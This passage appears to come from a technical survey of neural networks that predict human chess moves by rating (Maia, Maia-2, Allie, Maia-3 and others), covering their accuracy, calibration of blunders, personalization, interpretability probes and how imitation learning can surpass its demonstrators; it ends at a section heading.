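The right lesson for an AI system that learns from her games depends on who will make the later moves. The system should learn to sacrifice if it will play those moves itself and can find the follow-up, but to recommend the exchange if it will advise players like her.

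## Maia, Allie and Maia-3: predicting the move a player of a given rating will make

Forecasting how a position will turn out between people requires the probability that a person will play each move. Regan and Haworth calculated these probabilities from an engine's evaluations and two numbers describing the player. Since 2020, researchers have instead trained neural networks on tens or hundreds of millions of recorded games to predict the human move directly. The most accurate of these networks predicts the move played in 57% of positions.

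### Training a network on human moves

Leela Chess Zero learns by playing against itself. Its network gives each move in a position a probability, and training shifts these probabilities towards the moves that Leela's search ranks highest. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) kept the general design of the network but trained it on games between people to predict the move the person played, good or bad. They called the result Maia.

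Maia and its successors all learn to predict moves by minimising the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(aᵢ | xᵢ),

where aᵢ is the move the person played in the i-th of N positions, and xᵢ is the network's input, such as the position and the players' ratings. The loss is small when the network gave the played move a high probability, and very large when it gave that move a probability near zero.

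Suppose that in some position 60% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 10% blunder a knight. A network that outputs exactly these percentages has an average loss of 0.90, while one that outputs 90%, 5% and 5% has an average loss of 1.26. The true percentages give the lowest possible average loss, so with enough data the network's output should approach them. The calculation uses no engine evaluation, and the blunder counts as a correct prediction when someone plays it.

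A network's output describes a group of players, not any one person. If it gives castling a 60% probability in some position for players rated 1500, each player might castle six times out of ten, or six players out of ten might always castle and the rest never. The games rarely show which is true, because most positions after the opening occur only once.

Researchers usually report move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the network's most likely move is the one the person played. Accuracy measures only part of what the loss measures, since both networks in the example score 60% even though one is badly overconfident.

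### Maia: one network for each rating band

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games between players in its band. They tested the networks on about 500,000 positions per band, excluding the first ten plies of each game, which players often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left.

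They compared Maia with weakened engines, the usual way of making a humanlike opponent. They used Stockfish with its search limited to between 1 and 15 plies, and Leela networks saved at various points in training, from little better than random to very strong. The table shows where some of these models predicted best.

| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
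| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, weakest version listed | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version listed | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

At every depth, Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Even for weak players, the deepest searches were generally the best predictors. The mistakes a weakened engine makes are apparently not the ones people make. Leela's accuracy hardly depended on the player's rating.

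Each Maia network was most accurate near its own band, usually one band higher, and less accurate for players rated further above or below that. The drop was modest, since the lowest accuracy of any Maia network within the nine bands was 46%, when Maia 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Any two of the networks that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg compared chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions. A player's rating therefore matters for prediction, but in most positions the most likely move is the same for weaker and stronger club players.

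Maia predicts a player's move without searching ahead. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. A search replaces moves that look natural with moves that turn out well a few plies later, which many of the players Maia imitates don't find.

### Maia-2: one network for all ratings

Because the nine Maia networks were trained separately, their predictions can change erratically from one rating band to the next. For example, they may predict that players rated 1300 will find a move, players rated 1400 will miss it, and players rated 1500 will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs, an approach called skill conditioning.

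Maia-2 represents each rating band with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Everyone rated above 2000 shares one embedding. The network first turns the position into features. The embeddings of the player and the opponent then influence how much weight each feature gets, so the same position can lead to different predictions at different ratings.

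To measure consistency, Tang and colleagues counted the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rises with every step up in rating. This happened in 27% of positions with Maia-2 and about 1% with Maia. A perfect model would not reach 100%, because Anderson and colleagues found endgames in which stronger players blunder more often. Changing the player's own rating changed Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's did so in at most 6%.

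Maia-2 predicted moves slightly more accurately than the original Maia networks. Averaged over three groups of players, it scored 53.3%, almost two points above Maia 1500, the best single Maia network. But in practice, one would choose different Maia networks for players of different strengths. Taking the best of the three networks tested for each group raises Maia's average to 52.4% and cuts the gain to 0.8 points. Some of that gain came from extra training games, since Maia-2 scored 52.7% when Tang and colleagues restricted it to Maia's training data.

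### Allie: a game as a sequence of moves

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) presents Allie, a transformer that predicts the next chess move much as a language model predicts the next word. Its input is the players' ratings and the time control, followed by the moves played so far. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, an early transformer language model, and trained Allie on 91 million blitz games from 2022.

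Allie also predicts how long the player will think and who will win. For each move, its loss is

−ln p(move) + (predicted time − actual time)² + (predicted result − actual result)².

Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70, although they tended to be too short. Allie can also resign, which it did in 86% of positions where the human player resigned and in only 0.1% of the others.

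Zhang and colleagues added search mainly to bring Allie's playing strength closer to that of strong opponents, and they used its predicted thinking time to decide how far to search. Allie explores about 50 lines in an average position, and more where it predicts a person would stop to think. Search also slightly improved the accuracy of Allie's move predictions, from 55.7% to 55.9%, though it did not improve Maia's. The benefit appeared among players rated 2300 and above, who presumably calculate more.

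### Maia-3: between a weak and a strong embedding

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a transformer that takes the 64 squares of the board as input. The number of moves between two squares depends on the piece. Opposite corners are seven moves apart for a king but one move apart for a bishop on an open diagonal. Maia-3 therefore recalculates for each position how strongly each square should influence every other.

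Separate embeddings for each band, as in Maia-2, have two drawbacks. Players rated 1590 and 1610 fall into different bands, while players rated 2050 and 2700 fall into the same one. Maia-3 has just two learned embeddings, weak and strong, and mixes them according to the rating k:

e(k) = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.7, so the embedding is 70% weak and 30% strong. At 1510 it is 69.8% weak, so players with similar ratings get nearly identical embeddings. The method comes from Allie, which sets its endpoints at 500 and 3000 instead of 0 and 5000. Tang and colleagues chose separate rating bands for Maia-2 because play doesn't change linearly with rating. The mixed embedding does change linearly, but the network's later layers can still respond to it nonlinearly.

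Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that each 100-point rating band from 600 to 2600 carried about equal weight.

### The shared test

Zhang and colleagues' test set makes it possible to compare all four models. It has 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. It excludes the first five moves of each game and any move made with under 30 seconds left. For Maia, they used the network closest to the players' rating.

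| Model | Accuracy | Parameters (millions) | Input includes earlier moves or positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 | yes |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 | yes |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 | yes |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175,000 | yes |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 | no |
| Maia | 51.6% | 92 (nine networks) | unclear |

GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, received each game as text and predicted players' moves more accurately than both Maia and Maia-2.

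The comparison is somewhat unfair to Maia-2, which learned from rapid games, where players have more time than in blitz. Maia's entry in the last column is unclear because McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed the model to take the previous 12 plies as input, but Monroe and colleagues list it as using no history. If the test left out the history, it probably understated Maia's accuracy. Maia-3's lead over Allie is more secure because both models learned from blitz games and use history, and the margin of error is about 0.1 points.

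### What the history adds

Tang and colleagues left the history out of Maia-2 partly because it almost never affects which move is best. They also judged its effect on people's choices to be small. Measurements suggest otherwise. The previous 12 plies raised Maia's accuracy by about 3 points. Monroe and colleagues trained a small version of Maia-3 with different amounts of history and found

- 54.0% with the current position only
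- 55.4% with the seven previous positions
- 55.4% with the 31 previous positions.

The 1.4-point gain from only the last few moves is larger than Maia-3's lead over Allie, and it is greatest for low-rated players. This fits Anderson and colleagues' finding that blunder rates in the same endgame can depend on the opponent's previous move. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves carry information about the player. These moves might show, for instance, that he is playing worse than his rating.

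Position history doesn't explain all of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2. Given only the current position, the small version of Maia-3 still did 2 points better than Maia-2, with about a fifth as many parameters. Some of that 2-point difference may be due to Maia-2's training on rapid games.

### Why no model can reach 100%

In the earlier example, where 60% of players castle, a model that knows only the position and the rating can be right at most 60% of the time, by always predicting castling. Across all positions, its accuracy can't exceed the average share of the most popular move. The same person may also choose differently when the position comes up again, so even a perfect model of one player would make errors.

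The ceiling on a model's accuracy depends on its inputs, and extra information can raise it but never lower it. Suppose half of all players rated 1500 always castle in a certain position and the other half always attack. A model given only their rating can't do better than 50%, but one that is also given the player's identity could be right every time.

Nobody has measured the ceiling for ordinary middlegame positions, because they don't recur often enough to count the choices. Monroe and colleagues infer from their results that Maia-3 is close to it for low and intermediate ratings, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. They argue that these players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, while strong players are more consistent but choose moves that are harder to work out. If so, a larger network should help mainly with strong players. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested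 two sizes of Maia-3 on rapid games, with these results:

| Players' rating | 23 million parameters | 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 56.8% | 58.0% |

The larger network adds 0.2 points at the lowest ratings and 2.4 points at 2500–2800, as Monroe and colleagues' explanation predicts. But if gains level off, that shows only that enlarging this kind of network, with these inputs, would help little more. Other information might still improve the predictions.

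Accuracy falls again among the very best players, and Carlson shows that the ceiling isn't the reason. The Matilda model takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, adds Stockfish's scores for them, and learns how far to adjust each probability. This raised accuracy from 61.1% to 68.2% for people rated above 3000 on Lichess. To check whether the extra training data explained the gain, Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same games, one with the engine scores and one without. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. The gain was largest where Maia-3's top prediction failed tactically and the player had found Stockfish's choice instead, so elite players evidently calculate things that Maia-3 does not.

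Ratings also give Maia-3 little information at this level. Its training data grouped all players above 2600 together and gave that group no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down. In one middlegame position, entering ratings of 3200 cut the probability of its top move from 65% to 27%, a change that Carlson thinks the training data does not support.

Data on elite players also need careful filtering. In Carlson's raw data for ratings above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the decisions came from declared engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. A researcher who kept these accounts would mostly be measuring how well a model predicts engines. After filtering, only 105 people remained in the test for this level.

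### Learning one player's moves

A model can predict a player's moves more accurately if it is trained on enough of that player's games. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained Maia 1900 further on the games of each of 400 Lichess players rated between 1000 and 2000, producing a separate model for each player. On average, these personal models were 4 to 5 percentage points more accurate than the Maia network closest to the player's rating. The table shows how this gain depended on the number of games.

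| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Training on 1,000 of a player's own games made the predictions worse, probably because the network memorised quirks of the small sample, but training on 40,000 improved them by more than 5 points. Memorised openings can't explain the improvement, because it lasted throughout the game, and by ply 30 almost none of the positions had appeared in the player's training games. So even if rating-based models level off for club players, the players are more predictable than that plateau suggests.

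Few people have played enough games for this method. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that playing 5,000 games takes around 1,000 hours, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Their alternative, Maia4All, needs 20 games and works in two stages.

Training starts with a set of "prototype" players who have many games and are spread evenly across the ratings. Each prototype gets a personal embedding in place of Maia-2's embedding for a rating band, and the whole network is then trained further on the prototypes' games. This teaches the network to respond to differences between individuals. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototype and copies its embedding as a starting point. Training on the new player's games adjusts only this embedding, so there are far fewer parameters to fit than in a full personal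 model.

With 20 games, accuracy rose 1.8 points, from 51.4% to 53.2%. The older method gained as much with 5,000 games and about three times as much with 40,000. Tang and colleagues also adapted the two stages to language models, to mimic individual writers from small samples of text.

Personal embeddings have so far improved move prediction only slightly for famous players. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, fitted one for each of 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. They kept the rest of Maia-2 fixed. It had been trained on online rapid games, with all players rated above 2000 treated as one group, so it may have learned little about how grandmasters differ.

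Sogliuzzo and colleagues also object to accuracy as a measure of style because it penalises natural variation. If a player chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always plays the first move matches the player 60% of the time, while a model that varies exactly as the player does matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

They propose comparing the overall distribution of a model's moves with the player's. By their measure, adding search made the models more like the players, even though move-prediction accuracy fell from 45.5% to 26.3%. It seems unlikely that a model came to resemble Fischer more while predicting far fewer of his moves. Their measure reduces every move to one of 225 cells, and they acknowledge that search may have improved the score just by smoothing the distribution. Cross-entropy loss already handles variation without this problem, since it is lowest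 when the model's probabilities match the player's.

### Identifying players from their moves

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also used their 400 personal models to work out who had played a set of games. They ran every model on the games and named the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. Guessing at random would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Games | All moves | Without the first 10 plies | Without the first 30 plies |
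|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

A small advantage in accuracy is enough to identify the player because it accumulates over many moves. Suppose 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and the right model predicts 55% of them while each of the others predicts 50%. The right model gets about 1,650 correct and the others about 1,500, with a standard deviation of only 27 for each count. A player's preferred openings clearly help a lot in identifying them, but the method does far better than chance even on moves after the first 30 plies.

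The method could identify players from their mistakes alone. It was right 98.9% of the time using only moves that lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 98.3% using all moves. A classifier that used only how many centipawns each move lost never got above 1.4%, perhaps because players of similar strength lose about as much per move, even though they make different mistakes.

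This method needs a separate model for every candidate. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes a more direct method adapted from techniques for recognising speakers by their voices. A single network turns a player's games into an embedding of their style, and similar styles have nearby embeddings.

### What a rating leaves out

Players with the same rating can differ in their openings, how readily they attack and the mistakes they tend to make. Carlson tried to separate these differences from strength by giving Matilda a personal style vector of 32 numbers, in addition to the rating that Maia-3 already receives. For club players, the vector accounted for only 12% of the variation in ratings, so it mostly captured something other than strength. It lowered the loss by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 but by only 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500, perhaps because weaker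 players consider a wider range of moves. A new player's vector began to help after about 60 decisions, or roughly two games.

These improvements are much smaller than those from full personal training. For players above 2500, the vector hardly changed which move was predicted as most likely and mainly shifted probability among reasonable moves. A short vector probably can't hold everything a network learns from 40,000 games.

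A rating also leaves out the player's situation. None of the four models takes the time left on the clock as an input. The shared test excludes moves made with under 30 seconds left, so its results don't apply to the time scrambles in which Anderson and colleagues found the most blunders. Style may also matter less when time is short. In Carlson's data, the style vectors improved predictions when players had more than a minute left, but made them slightly worse in the last ten seconds.

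## Where the rating-conditioned predictors fail

A program can turn Maia or one of its successors into an artificial player with a chosen rating by picking each move at random according to the probabilities the network gives. Researchers testing a method for learning from people could use such a player as a simulated demonstrator and generate as many games as they need. But high move-matching accuracy doesn't show that the artificial player is a good substitute for a person.

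### Predicting blunders

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg treated blunders as a separate problem when they introduced Maia in 2020. They trained another network to predict whether a player's next move would be a serious mistake, rather than which move the player would choose. They also predicted whether a significant share of players would blunder in positions that hundreds of people had faced. The network beat the baselines on both tasks.

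In principle, a move predictor can estimate the chance of a blunder without a separate network. An engine marks which legal moves are blunders, and the predictor's probabilities for those moves are added up. This works only if the probabilities are right. Kumar S (2026) describes Otter, a network that predicts moves in rapid games from the position, the ratings, the last 20 moves and the time left. Its most likely move matched the human's in 55% of test positions, but Kumar S writes that blunders are "systematically underpredicted". This happens because training favours the most common move, and blunders are too rare to carry much weight in the loss.

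This could mean that Otter's top-ranked move is rarely a blunder, or that Otter gives blunders too low a probability. Only the second would be miscalibration. In the earlier position, 60% of players castle, 30% push a pawn and 10% blunder a knight. A network that outputs exactly these percentages ranks castling first, so its top move is never the blunder. But about 100 of every 1,000 moves sampled from its probabilities will be blunders, matching the human rate.

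Kumar S's explanation accounts for the top-ranked moves but not for low probabilities. In this example, the blunder makes up 10% of the moves but 26% of the average cross-entropy loss, because an unlikely move adds a large loss when it is played. If the network halves the blunder's probability to 5% and scales up the others, its average loss rises only from 0.898 to 0.919, so a network with limited data may not correct the error. But overestimating the blunder's probability also raises the loss, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the network would err in one direction. Kumar S supports the statement by describing Otter's top-ranked moves and doesn't compare predicted and actual blunder rates, so it is unclear whether Otter is miscalibrated at all.

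Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did make that comparison for two networks of their own. Both use Maia-3's design and learned from the same Lichess data. One also receives the time control, both players' clocks and the time they spent on the last eight plies, while the other receives zeros in place of these inputs. They sampled moves from each network's probabilities and scored them with Stockfish. The table shows blunder rates in positions where the player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

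| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Network with the clock | 11.4% |
| Network without the clock | 9.5% |
| Network with the clock, given false times that suggest no hurry | 9.0% |

The network with the clock as an input came close to the human blunder rate, even though blunders were rare in its training data and it used the usual cross-entropy loss. So neither the rarity of blunders nor the loss has to cause underprediction. The other network predicted too few blunders because it lacked the clock, which affects how often people err.

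For example, suppose 5% of players blunder in a position when they have plenty of time, 12% blunder when they have a few seconds, and 10% of players are short of time. A network that can't distinguish the two cases should predict 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 12% = 5.7%. This is the correct average across all players, but it is slightly too high for those with plenty of time and less than half the true rate for those with a few seconds.

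Dziwniel and Lu found the same pattern in average centipawn loss. People lost 60 centipawns per move when they had more than half their time left and 136 when they had less than 5%. The network without the clock played worse than people when there was plenty of time, but in severe time trouble it lost 15 fewer centipawns per move than they did. The network with the clock stayed within a few centipawns of the human average throughout.

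These results come from one training run per network. A correct overall blunder rate doesn't show that a network blunders where people do, since it could reach 11.4% by erring in positions where people rarely err. Otter is given clock times, so their absence can't explain its errors, though other missing information might.

In severe time trouble, the network without the clock made almost a fifth fewer blunders than people. Move-matching accuracy barely reveals this problem, because over all positions that network scored 55.5%, compared with 56.2% for the network with the clock.

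A simulated demonstrator should therefore sample its moves, because most of the rare errors disappear if it always plays the most likely move. Researchers also need to check its error rate under each condition their experiment depends on. Otherwise, a test of how well a method learns from hurried people might use simulated demonstrators that don't make the extra mistakes people make when they hurry.

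### Matching moves without matching strength

A model can predict moves well and still play at the wrong strength. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, gives an extreme example, a model that always gives the right move a probability of 95% and leaves the other 5% for absurd blunders. Over 40 moves, it blunders twice on average, and its chance of getting through the game without a blunder is

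0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13, or 13%.

Move-matching accuracy doesn't detect this, because the model's top move is always right. The 5% can be the probability of a single bad move or the total for many, such as twenty-five absurd moves at 0.2% each. If the total falls to 1%, the chance of a game with no such moves rises to 67%.

Cross-entropy loss barely increases as a result of this problem. Shifting 5% of the probability from sensible moves to absurd ones adds about 0.05 to the average loss, which is around 1.3 even for the best current models. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore play at quite different strengths.

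The damage should be greatest when a model imitates strong players. One extra blunder per 100 moves makes little difference to a beginner who already makes ten, but it doubles the number for an expert who makes one. Zhang and colleagues found such a weakness when they tested Allie and Maia in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They set each system to its opponent's rating and grouped the opponents into 200-point bands. For each band, they estimated the system's rating from its results and compared it with the opponents' average rating.

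| System | Average gap (rating points) | Estimated rating against 1100-rated players | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with equal search on every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with more search where people think longer | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie scored 11% against players rated above 2400. With search adapted to the predicted thinking time, it played about 390 rating points better against 2500-rated opponents, although its move-matching accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher. The two versions with search matched human moves equally often and used the same amount of computation on average, yet they were 210 rating points apart at this level.

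Search probably helps because it removes moves that lose quickly to a reply a strong player would see. But it made Allie worse at matching the strength of weak players. Against 1100-rated opponents, Allie was 34 rating points too strong without search and 96 points too strong with adaptive search. Some players also complained that Allie tended to blunder late in the game.

Sampling each move separately may cause another problem. Because the probabilities describe a group of players, the program may start a plan that one player would choose and then play a move that fits a different player's plan. It can also reach positions that are rare in human games, where its predictions are likely to be worse. Tests on recorded positions would miss these errors, so researchers should also check a simulated player's strength in complete games.

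Marcus compared three newer models on Lichess games from September 2026: Maia-3, Allie 2.0 (a larger successor to Allie), and Marcus's own Chessbook-1. The accuracy figures in the table come from 28,000 blitz positions. The other two columns are grades out of 100 on a scale Marcus devised.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Move-matching accuracy | Matching human strength | Play in time scrambles |
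|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessbook-1 | 199 | 57.3% | 81 | 84 |
| Maia-3 | 79 | 57.3% | 56 | 57 |
| Allie 2.0 | 5,600 | 57.5% | 48 | 99 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the grades for strength differ widely. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale. Marcus sells Chessbook-1, the opponent in practice games on a training site. Its main advantage in this comparison is matching strength, so an independent test would make that result more convincing.

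The result for time scrambles has better support. Marcus gives a competitor the highest grade. Maia-3's low grade is unsurprising because the model doesn't receive clock times and its training data leave out everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds. Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger network with clock inputs, and it was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 in severe time trouble. When they replaced the clock inputs with those from random positions in games with the same time control, its lead shrank by 4.3 points.

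A simulated demonstrator has to match both a player's strength and the player's moves, because neither ensures the other. In Marcus's tests, a version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating chose the human move only 24% to 40% of the time.

Misjudging a demonstrator's strength can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose researchers train a student on demonstrations from Allie without search, set to 2500, and the student reaches 2300. If the demonstrator plays at 2136, as it did against 2500-rated people, the student has surpassed it by more than 160 points. Researchers who assumed the demonstrator played at 2500 would conclude that the student was 200 points weaker.

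### Weak play from a model with strong knowledge

A model that plays like a beginner may still contain information that a beginner lacks. A network given a low rating might not detect that a piece is under attack, or it might detect the attack and still predict a move that ignores it. The predicted move would be the same in both cases.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, which has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest setting, then switches to the engine's best move at some higher setting and keeps predicting it at every setting above that. They define a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

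Jiao and colleagues then chose 172 concepts that a simple program can check on the board. Most concern a single square, such as whether a piece on e4 has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and open files controlled by a rook or queen. They trained linear probes to detect each concept from Maia-2's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers that the network calculates from the position and the ratings. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and uses the sum to classify the concept as present or absent.

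The probes were right about 96% of the time at every rating setting, where guessing would give 50%. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still right about 93% of the time at the lowest, without retraining. So Maia-2's internal state contains nearly the same information about these concepts whether it imitates a weak player or a strong one.

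This is less surprising because Maia-2 extracts the board's features before it takes the ratings into account. Information about attacked pieces may simply pass through the later layers. The probes also show only that the information is present, not that it affects the predicted move.

### Recovering better moves

To test whether the information was enough for better play, Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which turns the 1,024 numbers into a score for each move. This left the internal states unchanged. For each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions, they trained a separate output layer to choose the best move at every rating setting, then tested it on new positions.

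A second experiment used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks Maia-2's internal states into many separate features, to find features linked to each concept. It then amplified those features while Maia-2 processed the position, without retraining Maia-2. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | With amplified features | With retrained output layer |
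|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The 14.4% accuracy is low because Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest setting. The rise to 82.8% is still large. A linear layer can only reweight and combine its inputs, so the low-rating states must already have contained most of what it needed to pick the right move. Amplifying random features raised accuracy only to 16.3%, so the gain from amplifying the chosen features came from what those features encode.

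To test whether the output layers had learned to correct the low-rating states case by case, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only states from the highest setting. These layers still chose the best move in 80.0% of positions in the lowest band.

For each concept, Jiao and colleagues trained and tested the output layer only on positions where the best move deals with that concept, so the result does not mean that retraining one layer turned a weak player into a strong one. An output layer for attacks on a particular square can learn to prioritize saving the piece there. This is like telling a student that a puzzle's solution involves a threatened knight, a hint that players don't get in a real game. On positions selected for other concepts, the retrained output layers did worse on average than the original Maia-2 in every band except the lowest.

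### How the rating changes the calculation

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied the effect of the rating input on a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. It has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between the squares of the board. Litman removed the output of one head at a time and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the calculation for that move is then

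depth = Σ (layer number × change in score) / Σ (change in score),

where the sums run over all the heads and every change counts as positive. If removing heads in layer 2 causes changes that add up to 3, and removing heads in layer 6 causes changes that add up to 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1)/4 = 3.

Litman started with forks that attack the king and queen at once. The average depth increased with every 100-point step in the rating input from 700 to 2500. The total increase was 0.5 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks and 0.9 for knight forks. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating. For knight forks, two later heads contributed four to eight times as much at 2500 as at 700, and together made up 30% of the total effect at 2500.

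Growing confidence in good moves can't explain the shift. The calculation also moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper for blunders that leave a piece free to capture, although these moves became less likely as the rating rose. The shift was no larger for harder puzzles, with similar amounts for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

Both studies suggest that the rating changes how a fixed network uses what it has learned. But Litman did not test which concepts are present in Maia-3's internal states at low ratings. Some later heads contribute little at those ratings, so information that depends on them could be weaker or missing. Jiao and colleagues might not detect such a loss with their probes, because they only test for concepts that describe the current board. Finding a plan several moves long requires a different kind of knowledge, which they leave for future work.

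### Why this doesn't apply to weak players

A single network learned to predict the moves of players of every rating. To predict that a strong player will rescue a threatened knight, it needs information about the threat. Most of its calculations are the same at every rating, so it can still have that information when the input rating is low. The information may even help it predict which threats a weak player will miss.

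A person rated 1000 never had Maia-2's training on strong players' games. She may overlook a threat because she didn't check for it or because she doesn't understand it, and we can't tell which from Maia-2's internal state. To find out, we would have to test people, for example by pointing to a piece and asking whether it is safe. Salant and Spenkuch did something similar when they asked players to judge highlighted moves. It would also help to compare Maia-2 with the original Maia 1100, which was not trained to predict strong play. If probes found the same concepts in Maia 1100, those concepts could not have come from training on strong players' games.

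The extra knowledge does no harm if a simulated demonstrator only supplies moves with the right probabilities, because a system that learns from the moves has no access to the demonstrator's internal states. The knowledge does matter if an experiment retrains the demonstrator. For example, if researchers test a tutoring program on a simulated beginner and retrain the model on the tutor's corrections, the beginner might improve quickly because the model already contains the relevant concepts. The tutor would then look far more effective than it would be with real pupils.

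A language model told to imitate an unskilled rater could have the same problem, but this is only an analogy so far. Jiao and colleagues tested only Maia-2, and they say their results don't establish that language models work the same way.

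## Learning to play better than the players one imitates

People who train an AI system on human demonstrations usually want it to do better than the demonstrators. Imitation learning can achieve this even without an engine to mark the demonstrators' mistakes, but only if those mistakes are of the right kind.

### Why a faithful copy is no better than its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built Allie, trained chess networks on the games of weak players and asked when such a network can outplay all of them. They first proved that a network can't do this by faithfully copying its demonstrators. Suppose all demonstrators contribute equally to the data in every position. With unlimited data, the network learns to give each move its average probability across the demonstrators. If it samples its moves from these probabilities, it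 earns the average of the demonstrators' results, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's result.

The model can do better if it samples at a lower temperature. The temperature, τ, is a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model draws a move. In its usual form, sampling at temperature τ replaces each probability p(a) with

P(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ p(a′)^(1/τ).

At temperature τ = 1, the model's move probabilities stay the same. At τ = 0.5, each probability is squared and rescaled, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Near τ = 0, the model almost always plays its most likely move. In a softmax choice model, halving the temperature is the same as doubling the rationality parameter.

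Because the probabilities are averages over many players, the most likely move is the one that the most players would choose. A low temperature favors this move and so acts as a vote, which can remove errors that differ from player to player.

### Three players who are right 60% of the time

Suppose three players each find the best move 60% of the time, and a network learns from all three equally. In the first case, each player has a different favourite mistake, so the network assigns the best move a probability of 60% and each mistake 13.3%. In the second, all three have the same favourite mistake in every position and play it 40% of the time. In the third, all three find the best move in the same 60% of positions and play the same wrong move in the rest. The table shows how often the network plays the best move in each case.

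| Temperature | Different mistakes | Same mistake, 40% of the time in every position | Same mistake, always, in 40% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 69% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 84% | 60% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The vote can still pick the best move when players share a mistake. In the second case, the best move is the most popular one, so a low enough temperature selects it. The vote fails only where a wrong move is more popular than the best one, and changing the temperature does not correct this.

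The network does better here than the three players would by voting once. In the first case, such a vote would pick the best move 74% of the time, with ties broken at random. The network has learned the probabilities behind the votes, which is like holding the vote many times.

### What the theorem requires

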